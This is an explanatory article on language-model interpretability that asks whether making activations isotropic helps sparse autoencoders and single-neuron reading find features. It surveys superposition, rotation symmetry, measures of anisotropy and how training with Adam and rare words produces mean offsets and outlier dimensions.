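# Does making language model representations isotropic help or hinder finding features inside them?

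## How language models hold information as vectors, and what it means to find a feature

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Between input and prediction, it works only with lists of numbers, called vectors, and interpretability researchers try to find out which properties of the text those vectors carry. The vectors cluster around a common point some way from zero, vary much more along some directions than along others, and have a few entries with extreme values. This unevenness is called anisotropy. Its opposite, isotropy, means that vectors spread equally in every direction. Several methods make a model's vectors more isotropic. Whether this makes properties of the text easier or harder to find in the vectors depends on which part of the unevenness a method removes and which search technique researchers then use.

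### From tokens to the residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table assigns each token a vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and writes to it.

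In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the layers come in two kinds. An attention layer moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up something from an earlier "river". An MLP layer (a small feed-forward network) works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, passes every number in that list through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. Each entry of the long list is an MLP neuron. A common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For one token, the whole computation looks like this:

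```
r = embedding of the token
for each layer:
    r = r + Attention( Norm(r), Norm(r of earlier tokens) )
    r = r + MLP( Norm(r) )
scores for the next token = W_head · Norm(r)
```

"Norm" is a normalization step that keeps the numbers in a manageable range. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The simpler RMSNorm only divides the vector by its overall size and applies the gains.

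An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer, either in the residual stream or inside an MLP. A coordinate is one entry of that vector.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents: the text is in French, the subject of the sentence is plural, somebody has mentioned a dog. Most interpretability work assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions,

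$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Word vectors gave some of the early evidence, because the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, and a model could plausibly use many more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it kept more of them, in overlapping directions. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

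Storing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a readout along any one of them also picks up about 31% of a neighbour's value. If features are rare, two neighbours are seldom active together, and a nonlinear readout can clip the small errors that remain. Recovering the features depends heavily on this nonlinearity. For example, if two features lie on a single line and point opposite ways, the stored number is $f_1 - f_2$. ReLU reads $f_1$ correctly whenever $f_2$ is zero, and ReLU of the negated number reads $f_2$ correctly whenever $f_1$ is zero. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for two features in one dimension, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of their variance as the features get rarer, while the best linear readout stays at half.

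Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons respond to more than one feature.

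Neurons can be mixed for other reasons too. If two features lie exactly along two neurons, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions are still at right angles and the model has enough room for both. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap of feature directions rather than by the behaviour of neurons. Bricken and colleagues also found mixed neurons in models that they had forced to activate a single neuron at a time. They explain this with a toy case that has one on/off neuron and four equally likely features, each followed by a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to only one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training favours the mixed neuron. A better choice of axes might therefore separate the features in a polysemantic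 neuron, or might not, depending on why they were mixed.

### Sparse autoencoders, and reading neurons directly

If features lie along arbitrary directions, somebody has to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a finished model's activations. In its basic form it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

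$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. The loss penalizes both rebuilding errors and the total size of the entries in $f$, and the size penalty drives most entries to zero. Without the size penalty, the problem would have no unique answer, since infinitely many lists can produce the same activation. Each position in $f$ is a dictionary entry with two vectors. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes the entry's decoder column as the feature's direction and its encoder row as the detector for when the feature is present. The bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ lets the SAE subtract a fixed vector from every activation before encoding it.

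Newer versions mostly change the sparsity rule. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries for each activation. BatchTopK, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses throughout, keeps the $kB$ largest entries across a batch of $B$ activations, so one token may use more entries than another. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this batch-wide selection. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry.

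Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations sampled from a layer of 512 neurons. Such dictionaries have since become routine. Google's public Gemma Scope 2 collection covers every model in the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

The entries in a trained dictionary have no labels. To label one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active, or multiply its decoder direction by the model's output vectors to see which next words it promotes. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) illustrate both methods with an entry that responds to a passage about cooking starch and promotes "food", "Foods" and "products". Bricken and colleagues ask that the two kinds of evidence agree. Even then, some caution is needed,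 because Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

The older alternative is to read single neurons or coordinates. A researcher picks one coordinate of the activation, gathers the texts where its value is large, and describes what they have in common. This needs no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error, because the model computes the value directly. But it can only find features that lie along an axis, so the choice of axes determines what it can find, which is not true of an SAE.

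### The shape of the cloud

Imagine activations with just two coordinates, each one a dot on graph paper. In a typical model the dots would form something like a cigar, lying at a slant and some distance from the origin. The average position is the mean, $\mu$. The covariance matrix describes the shape around it:

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^{\top}\big]$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. When $\mu$ is zero and $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the cloud is centred and equally wide in every direction. Some work does not subtract the mean. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses the uncentred covariance $\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$, which equals $\Sigma + \mu\mu^{\top}$, so a large offset shared by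 all the vectors can be mistaken for large variance in that direction.

Centring slides the cigar to the origin. A rotation turns it and keeps every length and angle, so it is still a cigar. Whitening centres the cloud and then squeezes it until it is equally wide all round:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

Whitening changes the angles between feature directions. Suppose the vectors form a cigar-shaped cloud three times as long as it is wide, and two features point 45 degrees to either side of its long axis, at right angles to each other. Whitening divides everything along the long axis by three, which leaves the two directions about 143 degrees apart, so features that did not interfere before now do. In other cases, whitening reduces the overlap between features.

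A representation can have equal variance in every direction whether or not its features line up with the coordinate axes. Suppose the data points are spread evenly along the four arms of a plus sign, with one feature along each axis. The variance is already equal in every direction, so whitening has no differences to remove, and each coordinate measures one feature. Rotating the plus sign by 45 degrees leaves the covariance unchanged, but each coordinate is now a mixture of both features. Equalizing variance, removing alignment with the axes, and removing a shared offset are therefore three separate operations.

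Rotation and whitening also affect the two methods differently. If we rotate every activation, and rotate the SAE's encoder, decoder and decoder bias to match, the entries of $f$ and the loss don't change. So rotation should not in principle affect an SAE, although it can ruin the reading of single coordinates. Whitening does change the SAE's problem, because it changes how much an error in each direction adds to the squared error in the loss.

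### Arbitrary axes and privileged ones

In theory the coordinates of the residual stream mean nothing in particular. Elhage and colleagues gave the argument in a sentence in 2021: one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that touches it, and get the same behaviour. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* sets out the algebra. Write a layer as $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is whatever nonlinear step happens in the middle, and take any rotation $Q$, so that $Q^{\top}Q = I$. Replace $x$ by $Qx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}$, and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$. The new layer computes

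$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}Qx) = QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x) = QF(x).$$

The adjusted input weights undo the rotation before the nonlinearity, and the adjusted output weights reapply it afterwards. Adding the layer's output to the stream gives $Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x))$, which is the original stream rotated by $Q$. If we adjust every layer this way, rotate the embeddings, and undo the rotation at the final output, the model makes identical predictions with different coordinates.

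Normalization complicates this only slightly. RMSNorm divides by a length, which rotation does not change, and the next matrix can absorb the learned gains. LayerNorm also subtracts the average, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, but *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) shows how to fold that step into the neighbouring matrices. The paper proves that rotating the stream throughout a network, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the output unchanged, and uses this result to compress models. Its method rotates the stream so that the axes follow the directions of greatest variation, then deletes the least important ones. This can remove up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tests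 the symmetry in practice and reports that rotating a trained model of 200 million parameters barely changed its loss.

Whitening the residual stream inside a running model changes what the model computes. Adjusting the weight matrices could compensate for the whitening itself, but RMSNorm would still divide each vector by a different length than before. Whitening a stored copy of the activations for analysis does not affect the model.

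Unlike the residual stream, MLP neurons can't be rotated freely, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$, ReLU outputs $(1, 0)$, and rotating that output by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotating the inputs first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, and no change of weights can compensate for the rotation. Neurons can still be reordered freely, so *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), a scheme for disguising a model's internal vectors, rotates the residual stream but only shuffles the neurons inside the MLP. Axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from randomly rotated ones form a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) points out that a privileged basis makes it reasonable to look for features along its axes, but doesn't guarantee that they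 are there.

Examining individual MLP neurons still seems to be a useful way to find features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched the open model Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that could account for its handling of subject-verb agreement. Sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates from the MLP's output, which uses the residual stream's axes. With a better way of scoring each unit's contribution, about 200 neurons were nearly enough, roughly as few as with SAE entries. These results cover only one narrow grammatical task.

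The residual stream's own coordinates are slightly less arbitrary than the theory implies. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each unit of one model to its best-correlated unit in another and tested the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This gap is tiny, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation they could find did far better than either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the axes of independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model, differ by what looks like a purely random rotation, and that undoing it lets an SAE trained on one copy work on another. The two findings seem to conflict but are probably compatible, because a difference of 0.02 could easily go unnoticed in a comparison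 of whole coordinate systems.

Even a slight preference for the native axes needs explaining, and some coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than those of any other. Elhage and colleagues trained models with random rotations inserted wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. These models performed as well as ordinary ones, so alignment with the axes looks like a side effect. But a rotation doesn't change the length of a shared offset or the unevenness of the spread, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model needs either. Is a language model's anisotropy an accident of training, or is it part of how the model computes? And how does removing it affect the features that one can find by reading single neurons and coordinates, and those that a sparse autoencoder can find?

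## Four ways activations can be anisotropic, and how each is measured

Researchers use "anisotropic" for four different properties of activations. Removing each one requires a different operation, and no single measure detects all four.

A mean offset is an average activation that is large compared with the variation around it. The activations then all lie in roughly the same direction from the origin, even if they scatter evenly around their mean. Subtracting the mean removes the offset, while rotation only changes its direction.

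Uneven variance is the cigar shape described in the previous section. Whitening removes it, while centring and rotation do not.

An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are far larger than those of the other coordinates on most inputs. It is defined relative to the model's own axes, so a random rotation removes it by spreading the large values over all the coordinates, but the underlying offset or variance remains. If the coordinate has nearly the same large value for every token, it is a mean offset along an axis, which centring removes. If the value varies widely from token to token, it is uneven variance along an axis, which whitening removes.

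A massive activation is an extreme value that appears at only a few tokens, often the first one in the text. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes these values, which occur on particular inputs, from outliers that persist in the same coordinate across all inputs. A few massive activations can dominate a mean or covariance matrix that covers thousands of tokens, so it makes sense to set those tokens apart before computing either.

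| | Centring | Whitening | Random rotation | Setting extreme tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | removes it | removes it | changes its direction only | little effect |
| Uneven variance | no effect | removes it | changes its directions only | removes the part those tokens cause |
| Outlier dimension | removes the constant part | shrinks it to ordinary size | spreads it over all coordinates | little effect |
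| Massive activation | no real effect | rescales it and distorts other tokens | spreads it over all coordinates, but the token's vector stays as long | removes it |

### One coordinate fixed at 30

Suppose an activation has 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2 model. The first 767 vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last always equals 30.

The most common measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen activations $x$ and $y$:

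$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}\right]$$

The average cosine similarity is 1 when all activations point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. In the example, the fixed coordinate adds $30^2 = 900$ to every dot product, and the other 767 products cancel on average. Each squared length is about $900 + 767 = 1667$, so the cosine is about $900/1667$, or 0.54.

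Simon and colleagues instead compare the length of the mean directly with the size of the spread,

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. Here $\gamma$ is $30/\sqrt{767}$, about 1.08. If activations have similar lengths, the average cosine is roughly $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, so the two measures carry much the same information. But the cosine is hard to read near its maximum. An offset ten times the spread gives 0.990, and one twenty times the spread gives 0.998. Simon and colleagues developed $\gamma$ to predict how many entries of a sparse autoencoder never activate.

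Neither number depends on the choice of axes. Kurtosis does. It measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are, and here the numbers are the $n$ entries of a single activation, with average $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

Entries from a Gaussian distribution have a kurtosis of 3, which some papers subtract to report "excess" kurtosis. The example has a kurtosis of about 224, nearly all of it from the fixed coordinate.

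A random rotation spreads the 30 over all 768 coordinates, typically about 1.1 on each. This lowers the kurtosis to about 3 but leaves the cosine at 0.54. Centring sets the fixed coordinate to zero, which brings the cosine to 0 and the kurtosis to about 3. The spread around the mean was already even before either step, except in the one direction that has no spread.

To measure that spread, one needs the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ along the principal axes of the cloud, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The participation ratio combines them into an effective number of dimensions:

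$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

It equals $n$ when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. The example scores 767.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, start from the same variances. They rescale the list of variances to length $\sqrt{n}$, giving $\hat{\lambda}$, and measure its distance from a list of ones. This distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the isotropy defect $\delta$, from which they compute the score $\iota$:

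$$\delta = \frac{\lVert\hat{\lambda}-\mathbf{1}\rVert}{\sqrt{2(n-\sqrt{n})}}, \qquad \iota = \frac{\left(n-\delta^2(n-\sqrt{n})\right)^2-n}{n(n-1)}$$

The formula looks complicated, but substituting $\delta$ into it turns the squared term into $n \cdot \mathrm{PR}$, which leaves

$$\iota = \frac{\mathrm{PR}-1}{n-1}.$$

IsoScore is thus the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The example scores 0.999, which is almost perfect isotropy, although its average cosine suggests strong anisotropy.

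### How the measures disagree

Two changes to the example show what each measure misses. In the first, the large coordinate is randomly +30 or −30. In the second, all 768 coordinates are ordinary, except that one jumps to 3,000 at one token in a thousand.

| The unusual coordinate | Average cosine | $\gamma$ | Participation ratio | IsoScore | Kurtosis of a typical token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
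| always 30 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 767 | 0.999 | 224 |
| always 30, after random rotation | 0.54 | 1.08 | 767 | 0.999 | 3 |
| always 30, after centring | 0 | 0 | 767 | 0.999 | 3 |
| +30 or −30 at random | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 0.003 | 224 |
| 3,000 at one token in 1,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 0.0002 | 3 |

When the coordinate flips sign, pairs of tokens have a cosine of about +0.54 or −0.54, which average to zero. Average cosine and $\gamma$ therefore look normal, even though one direction accounts for more than half of the variance.

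The participation ratio detects this but exaggerates it, because squaring the variances gives the largest ones most of the weight. A value of 3.4 suggests that the activations occupy three or four dimensions, even though they vary equally along 767 dimensions. Another common measure, the number of principal components needed to account for 98% of the variance, is 735 for the same activations.

Kurtosis can't distinguish a coordinate that is always 30 from one that switches between 30 and −30. It also detects only one kind of alignment with the axes. If every coordinate were +1 or −1 at random, each axis would carry its own independent signal, yet kurtosis would be 1, lower than for a Gaussian.

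The rare value of 3,000 causes the most trouble, lowering the participation ratio to 1.2 even though 999 of every 1,000 tokens are perfectly isotropic. Whitening makes the problem worse by dividing the affected coordinate by about 95, which shrinks its spread on ordinary tokens from 1 to about 0.01 and leaves the extreme tokens at about 32. The whitened cloud still gets a perfect IsoScore. Scaling every activation to the same length first avoids most of the problem and returns the participation ratio to about 767. For a related reason, Simon and colleagues normalize each token before computing $\gamma$, since differences in overall size between tokens would otherwise inflate the spread.

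Variance measures also need enough tokens. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, show that IsoScore comes out too low when the sample is small relative to the number of coordinates. For Gaussian data the size of the error is easy to estimate, because a sample of $N$ tokens gives roughly

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

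The test case is a 768-dimensional cloud with a true IsoScore of 0.86. By this formula, estimating it from 700 tokens would give about 0.44. But if the true participation ratio is 10, a few thousand tokens are plenty.

### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

Most early claims about anisotropy in language models rested on average cosine. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared the vectors that ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 produced for randomly chosen words in sentences. In GPT-2, the average cosine was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, and used the average as a baseline for other comparisons. For example, if random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than a typical random pair, so the model is separating them strongly.

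A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution can be measured. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to three "rogue dimensions" usually dominate the sum. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of an average cosine of 0.885. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99%. In the older Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, the largest share was 3%. The narrow cone was therefore mostly a shift along a few axes. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

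A constant shift would do limited harm, because it raises all the cosines together, and the differences between pairs still come from the rest of the space. Timkey and van Schijndel checked this by deleting the dominant coordinates and comparing the cosines before and after. In BERT's layer 11, the cosines computed without the top coordinate explained less than 5% of the variance in the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one coordinate was deleted and 23% after three were. So these coordinates also varied a great deal from token to token, and they largely determined which tokens looked similar.

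High cosines can also arise without any dominant coordinate. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski et al., 2023) studied sentence vectors, each the average of a sentence's token vectors. In the output layer of multilingual BERT, the average cosine was 0.61, and no coordinate contributed more than 0.03 of it. In layer 8 of the multilingual model XLM-R, by contrast, a single coordinate contributed 0.77 of an average cosine of 0.92. Averaging over tokens probably raises all these figures, because it cancels much of the variation between tokens but leaves their shared offset.

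Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argued that the space is isotropic within isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, grouped the vectors into clusters, centred each cluster and measured isotropy again. BERT and its variant RoBERTa were then almost isotropic, but GPT-2 was not, which contradicts what Cai and colleagues found. Rajaee and Pilehvar suspect that the results conflict because the earlier work used cosine. This is plausible, because the average cosine of a centred cluster is close to zero whatever its shape.

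Rudman and colleagues make a general case against using average cosine to measure isotropy. They define isotropy as a covariance matrix proportional to the identity, so the mean doesn't affect it. But moving an isotropic cloud of points away from the origin raises its average cosine towards 1. Average cosine also misses differences in variance, since it stays at zero for a centred cloud even when one direction has 75 times the variance of another. The effect of the mean matters in practice because entries of GPT-2's mean vector range from about −32 to 198. When they applied IsoScore to GPT, GPT-2, BERT and a smaller version of BERT, every layer scored below 0.18. Deeper layers were not significantly less isotropic than earlier ones, although they had appeared to be when measured by average cosine.

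The mathematics is right, but the conclusion that average cosine doesn't measure isotropy depends on the definition of isotropy. An offset is a real departure from pointing equally in every direction, and average cosine measures it reasonably well. However, neither a high nor a low average cosine is evidence of how evenly the variance is spread.

IsoScore also has a limitation when the data form clusters. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that no set of points can be both isotropic and well clustered, because tight clusters need small distances between members while isotropy needs all distances to be large. When they adjusted word and sentence vectors directly to make categories easy to separate, IsoScore fell as the clusters tightened. But the claim does not hold in general. Four equally large, tight clusters at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and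 (0, −1) have equal variance in both directions and a perfect IsoScore. They acknowledge that their argument leaves out a normalizing term, which would explain why the claim fails in this example. Clustering and isotropy do conflict when there are fewer clusters than dimensions, since $k$ very tight clusters can spread over at most $k-1$ directions. For two categories in a space of several hundred dimensions, good clustering therefore forces IsoScore down.

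Trott and Rivière (2026) say in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* that no measure of anisotropy is universally accepted. They use average cosine distance after centring the vectors of each sentence. Centring leaves this measure little to detect, and multilingual models scored only about 0.02 lower on it than monolingual models.

### Measurements on current models

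Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured both offset and variance in 21 models. They averaged the cosine similarity of 5,000 random pairs of activations to measure offset, and counted the principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance. The counts below come from the layer where each model mixed its languages most.

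| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |

Two models can have the same average cosine but different geometry. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B share an average cosine that corresponds to an offset roughly ten times the spread. Both have 4,096 coordinates, but two directions hold nearly all of Qwen's variance, while OPT's variance is spread over most of the space.

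The offset also had little effect on how tokens relate to one another. Holmström and colleagues scored how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages, before and after centring the activations. Centring changed the score, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.003 across the 21 models. A large offset makes all tokens look similar without necessarily changing which ones are most similar to one another.

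Training can change average cosine and IsoScore separately. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) continued training nine Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models on African languages, with an added penalty on either high cosine or low IsoScore in the final layer. In Qwen3 8B, the cosine penalty lowered average cosine by 0.69 and left IsoScore unchanged to three decimal places. In Gemma 3 1B, the IsoScore penalty raised IsoScore by 0.029, while average cosine fell by 0.012, slightly less than it did without a penalty.

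Average cosine also depends heavily on which tokens are compared. Before this extra training, Meyer and Buys compared 30 languages and found that those with less text on the web tended to have higher cosines. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the amount of text and average cosine was −0.95. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares only the last tokens of different prompts, and reports averages of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and 0.8 for Pythia, with little change from layer to layer. Earlier work had found that cosine rises through the layers of Llama, but it compared tokens within a single prompt, which share much of their context. An average cosine for Llama is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the pairs of tokens.

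*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports the participation ratio for small models with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. The ratio drops to about 10 in the middle of the network and climbs to 70 or more at the last layer. On the IsoScore scale, that is a rise from about 0.01 to 0.09. The last layer is still far from isotropic, but the trend is the opposite of the one Ethayarajh's cosines suggested for GPT-2, a model of the same size.

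Directions with high variance don't necessarily carry useful information. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify which of ten languages an activation came from. At the layers where two directions held 98% of the variance, classifiers that used only those two directions did no better than chance, while classifiers that used all the other directions were right 96% to 99% of the time. Every token may vary along those two directions, or a few massive activations may account for nearly all the variance, as in the example with the value of 3,000. The chance-level results would fit the second explanation, and repeating the measurement without the most extreme tokens would test it.

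## Why training produces a shared offset and outlier dimensions

A transformer's native coordinate axes have almost no special role when its weights are random. De Varda and colleagues followed Pythia models of five sizes through training and matched the coordinates of separately trained copies at each stage. Before training, the native axes matched better than rotated ones by an average of 0.003, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the increase in this gap came after about 30,000 steps, or 60 billion tokens, and the gap kept growing until the last checkpoint.

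Researchers have proposed four causes of anisotropy: how the output layer treats rare words, the attention mechanism, the dependence of gradients on activations, and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The first three can produce an offset or uneven variance, but only the optimizer is a good explanation for why either would line up with single coordinates.

### Rare words and the output layer

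To predict the next token, a model compares its final activation $h$ with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. Token $i$ gets the score $e_i \cdot h$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. If the correct token is $t$, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes each token's vector by

$$\Delta e_i = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[i=t] - p_i\big)\,h ,$$

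where $\mathbb{1}[i=t]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The correct token's vector moves towards $h$, and all the others move away from it.

*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) used this to explain why nearly every pair of word vectors in a transformer trained to translate had a positive cosine, whereas Word2Vec's vectors spread out around the origin. More than 90% of the words in the training data each made up less than 0.1% of the text. A rare word is almost never the correct answer, so nearly every training step moves its vector away from the current $h$. If the activations share a direction, the rare words' vectors all move in the opposite direction.

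For a word that never appears, Gao and colleagues prove that the best vector is infinitely long whenever some direction has a negative dot product with every $h$. Such a direction exists exactly when no weighted average of the activations equals zero. LayerNorm almost guarantees this. Its entries sum to zero before it applies the gains $\gamma_j$ and offsets $\beta_j$, so every output satisfies

$$\sum_j \frac{h_j}{\gamma_j} = \sum_j \frac{\beta_j}{\gamma_j}.$$

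Unless the right-hand side is zero, all the activations lie on a hyperplane that doesn't pass through the origin. RMSNorm doesn't impose this constraint, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to the many newer models that use it.

The bigger gap in this account is that it ignores the sum of the changes to all the vectors, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that the average token vector therefore can't move under gradient descent, with or without momentum. The vectors for rare words may still drift together, but the vectors for frequent words must balance them.

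Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, breaks this balance because it divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. Gradient descent moves their vectors by $0.5\eta h$, $-0.3\eta h$ and $-0.2\eta h$, which sum to zero. On its first step, Adam moves every entry by the full learning rate, so one vector moves by $\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(h)$, the other two move by $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(h)$, and the average shifts. The effect persists in a real vocabulary because rare tokens have small gradients, which Adam scales up. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that a token's average squared gradient was roughly proportional to its frequency.

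They tested the explanation by scaling all token vectors by the same amount, the average over the vocabulary. In a model of 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, this reduced the length of the mean vector from 82% of the average vector's length to 3%. Training the token vectors with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead reduced it to 2%. In a model of 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, the shared scaling reduced it from 41% to 14%. This is good evidence that Adam causes most of the offset in the vocabulary vectors.

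Some offset remains, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect it comes from weight tying, which uses one table for both input and output vectors. Their derivation covers only the gradients from the output layer, but a tied table also receives gradients from the input side. They cite Machina and Mercer (2024), who found that the large Pythia models, which don't tie the two tables, are more isotropic than similar models.

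So rare words and Adam together explain a mean offset in the vocabulary vectors. In a tied model, the offset also enters the residual stream at the first layer. Its size is harder to predict. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the embedding tables of six recent large models and finds that GPT-OSS-120B's is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic one. Every language model's training data contains rare words, so other training choices must matter a great deal.

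### Attention and the layers in between

Rare words do not seem to be the only cause of anisotropy. Models that read and write single characters or bytes have few rare entries in their vocabularies, but Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested several such models and found high average cosine similarity in at least one layer of each. In the speech models they tested, the average was at least 0.2 in every layer. Several image transformers were anisotropic too, although two had low cosine similarity in all layers. Most of the convolutional image networks, an older design, were close to isotropic.

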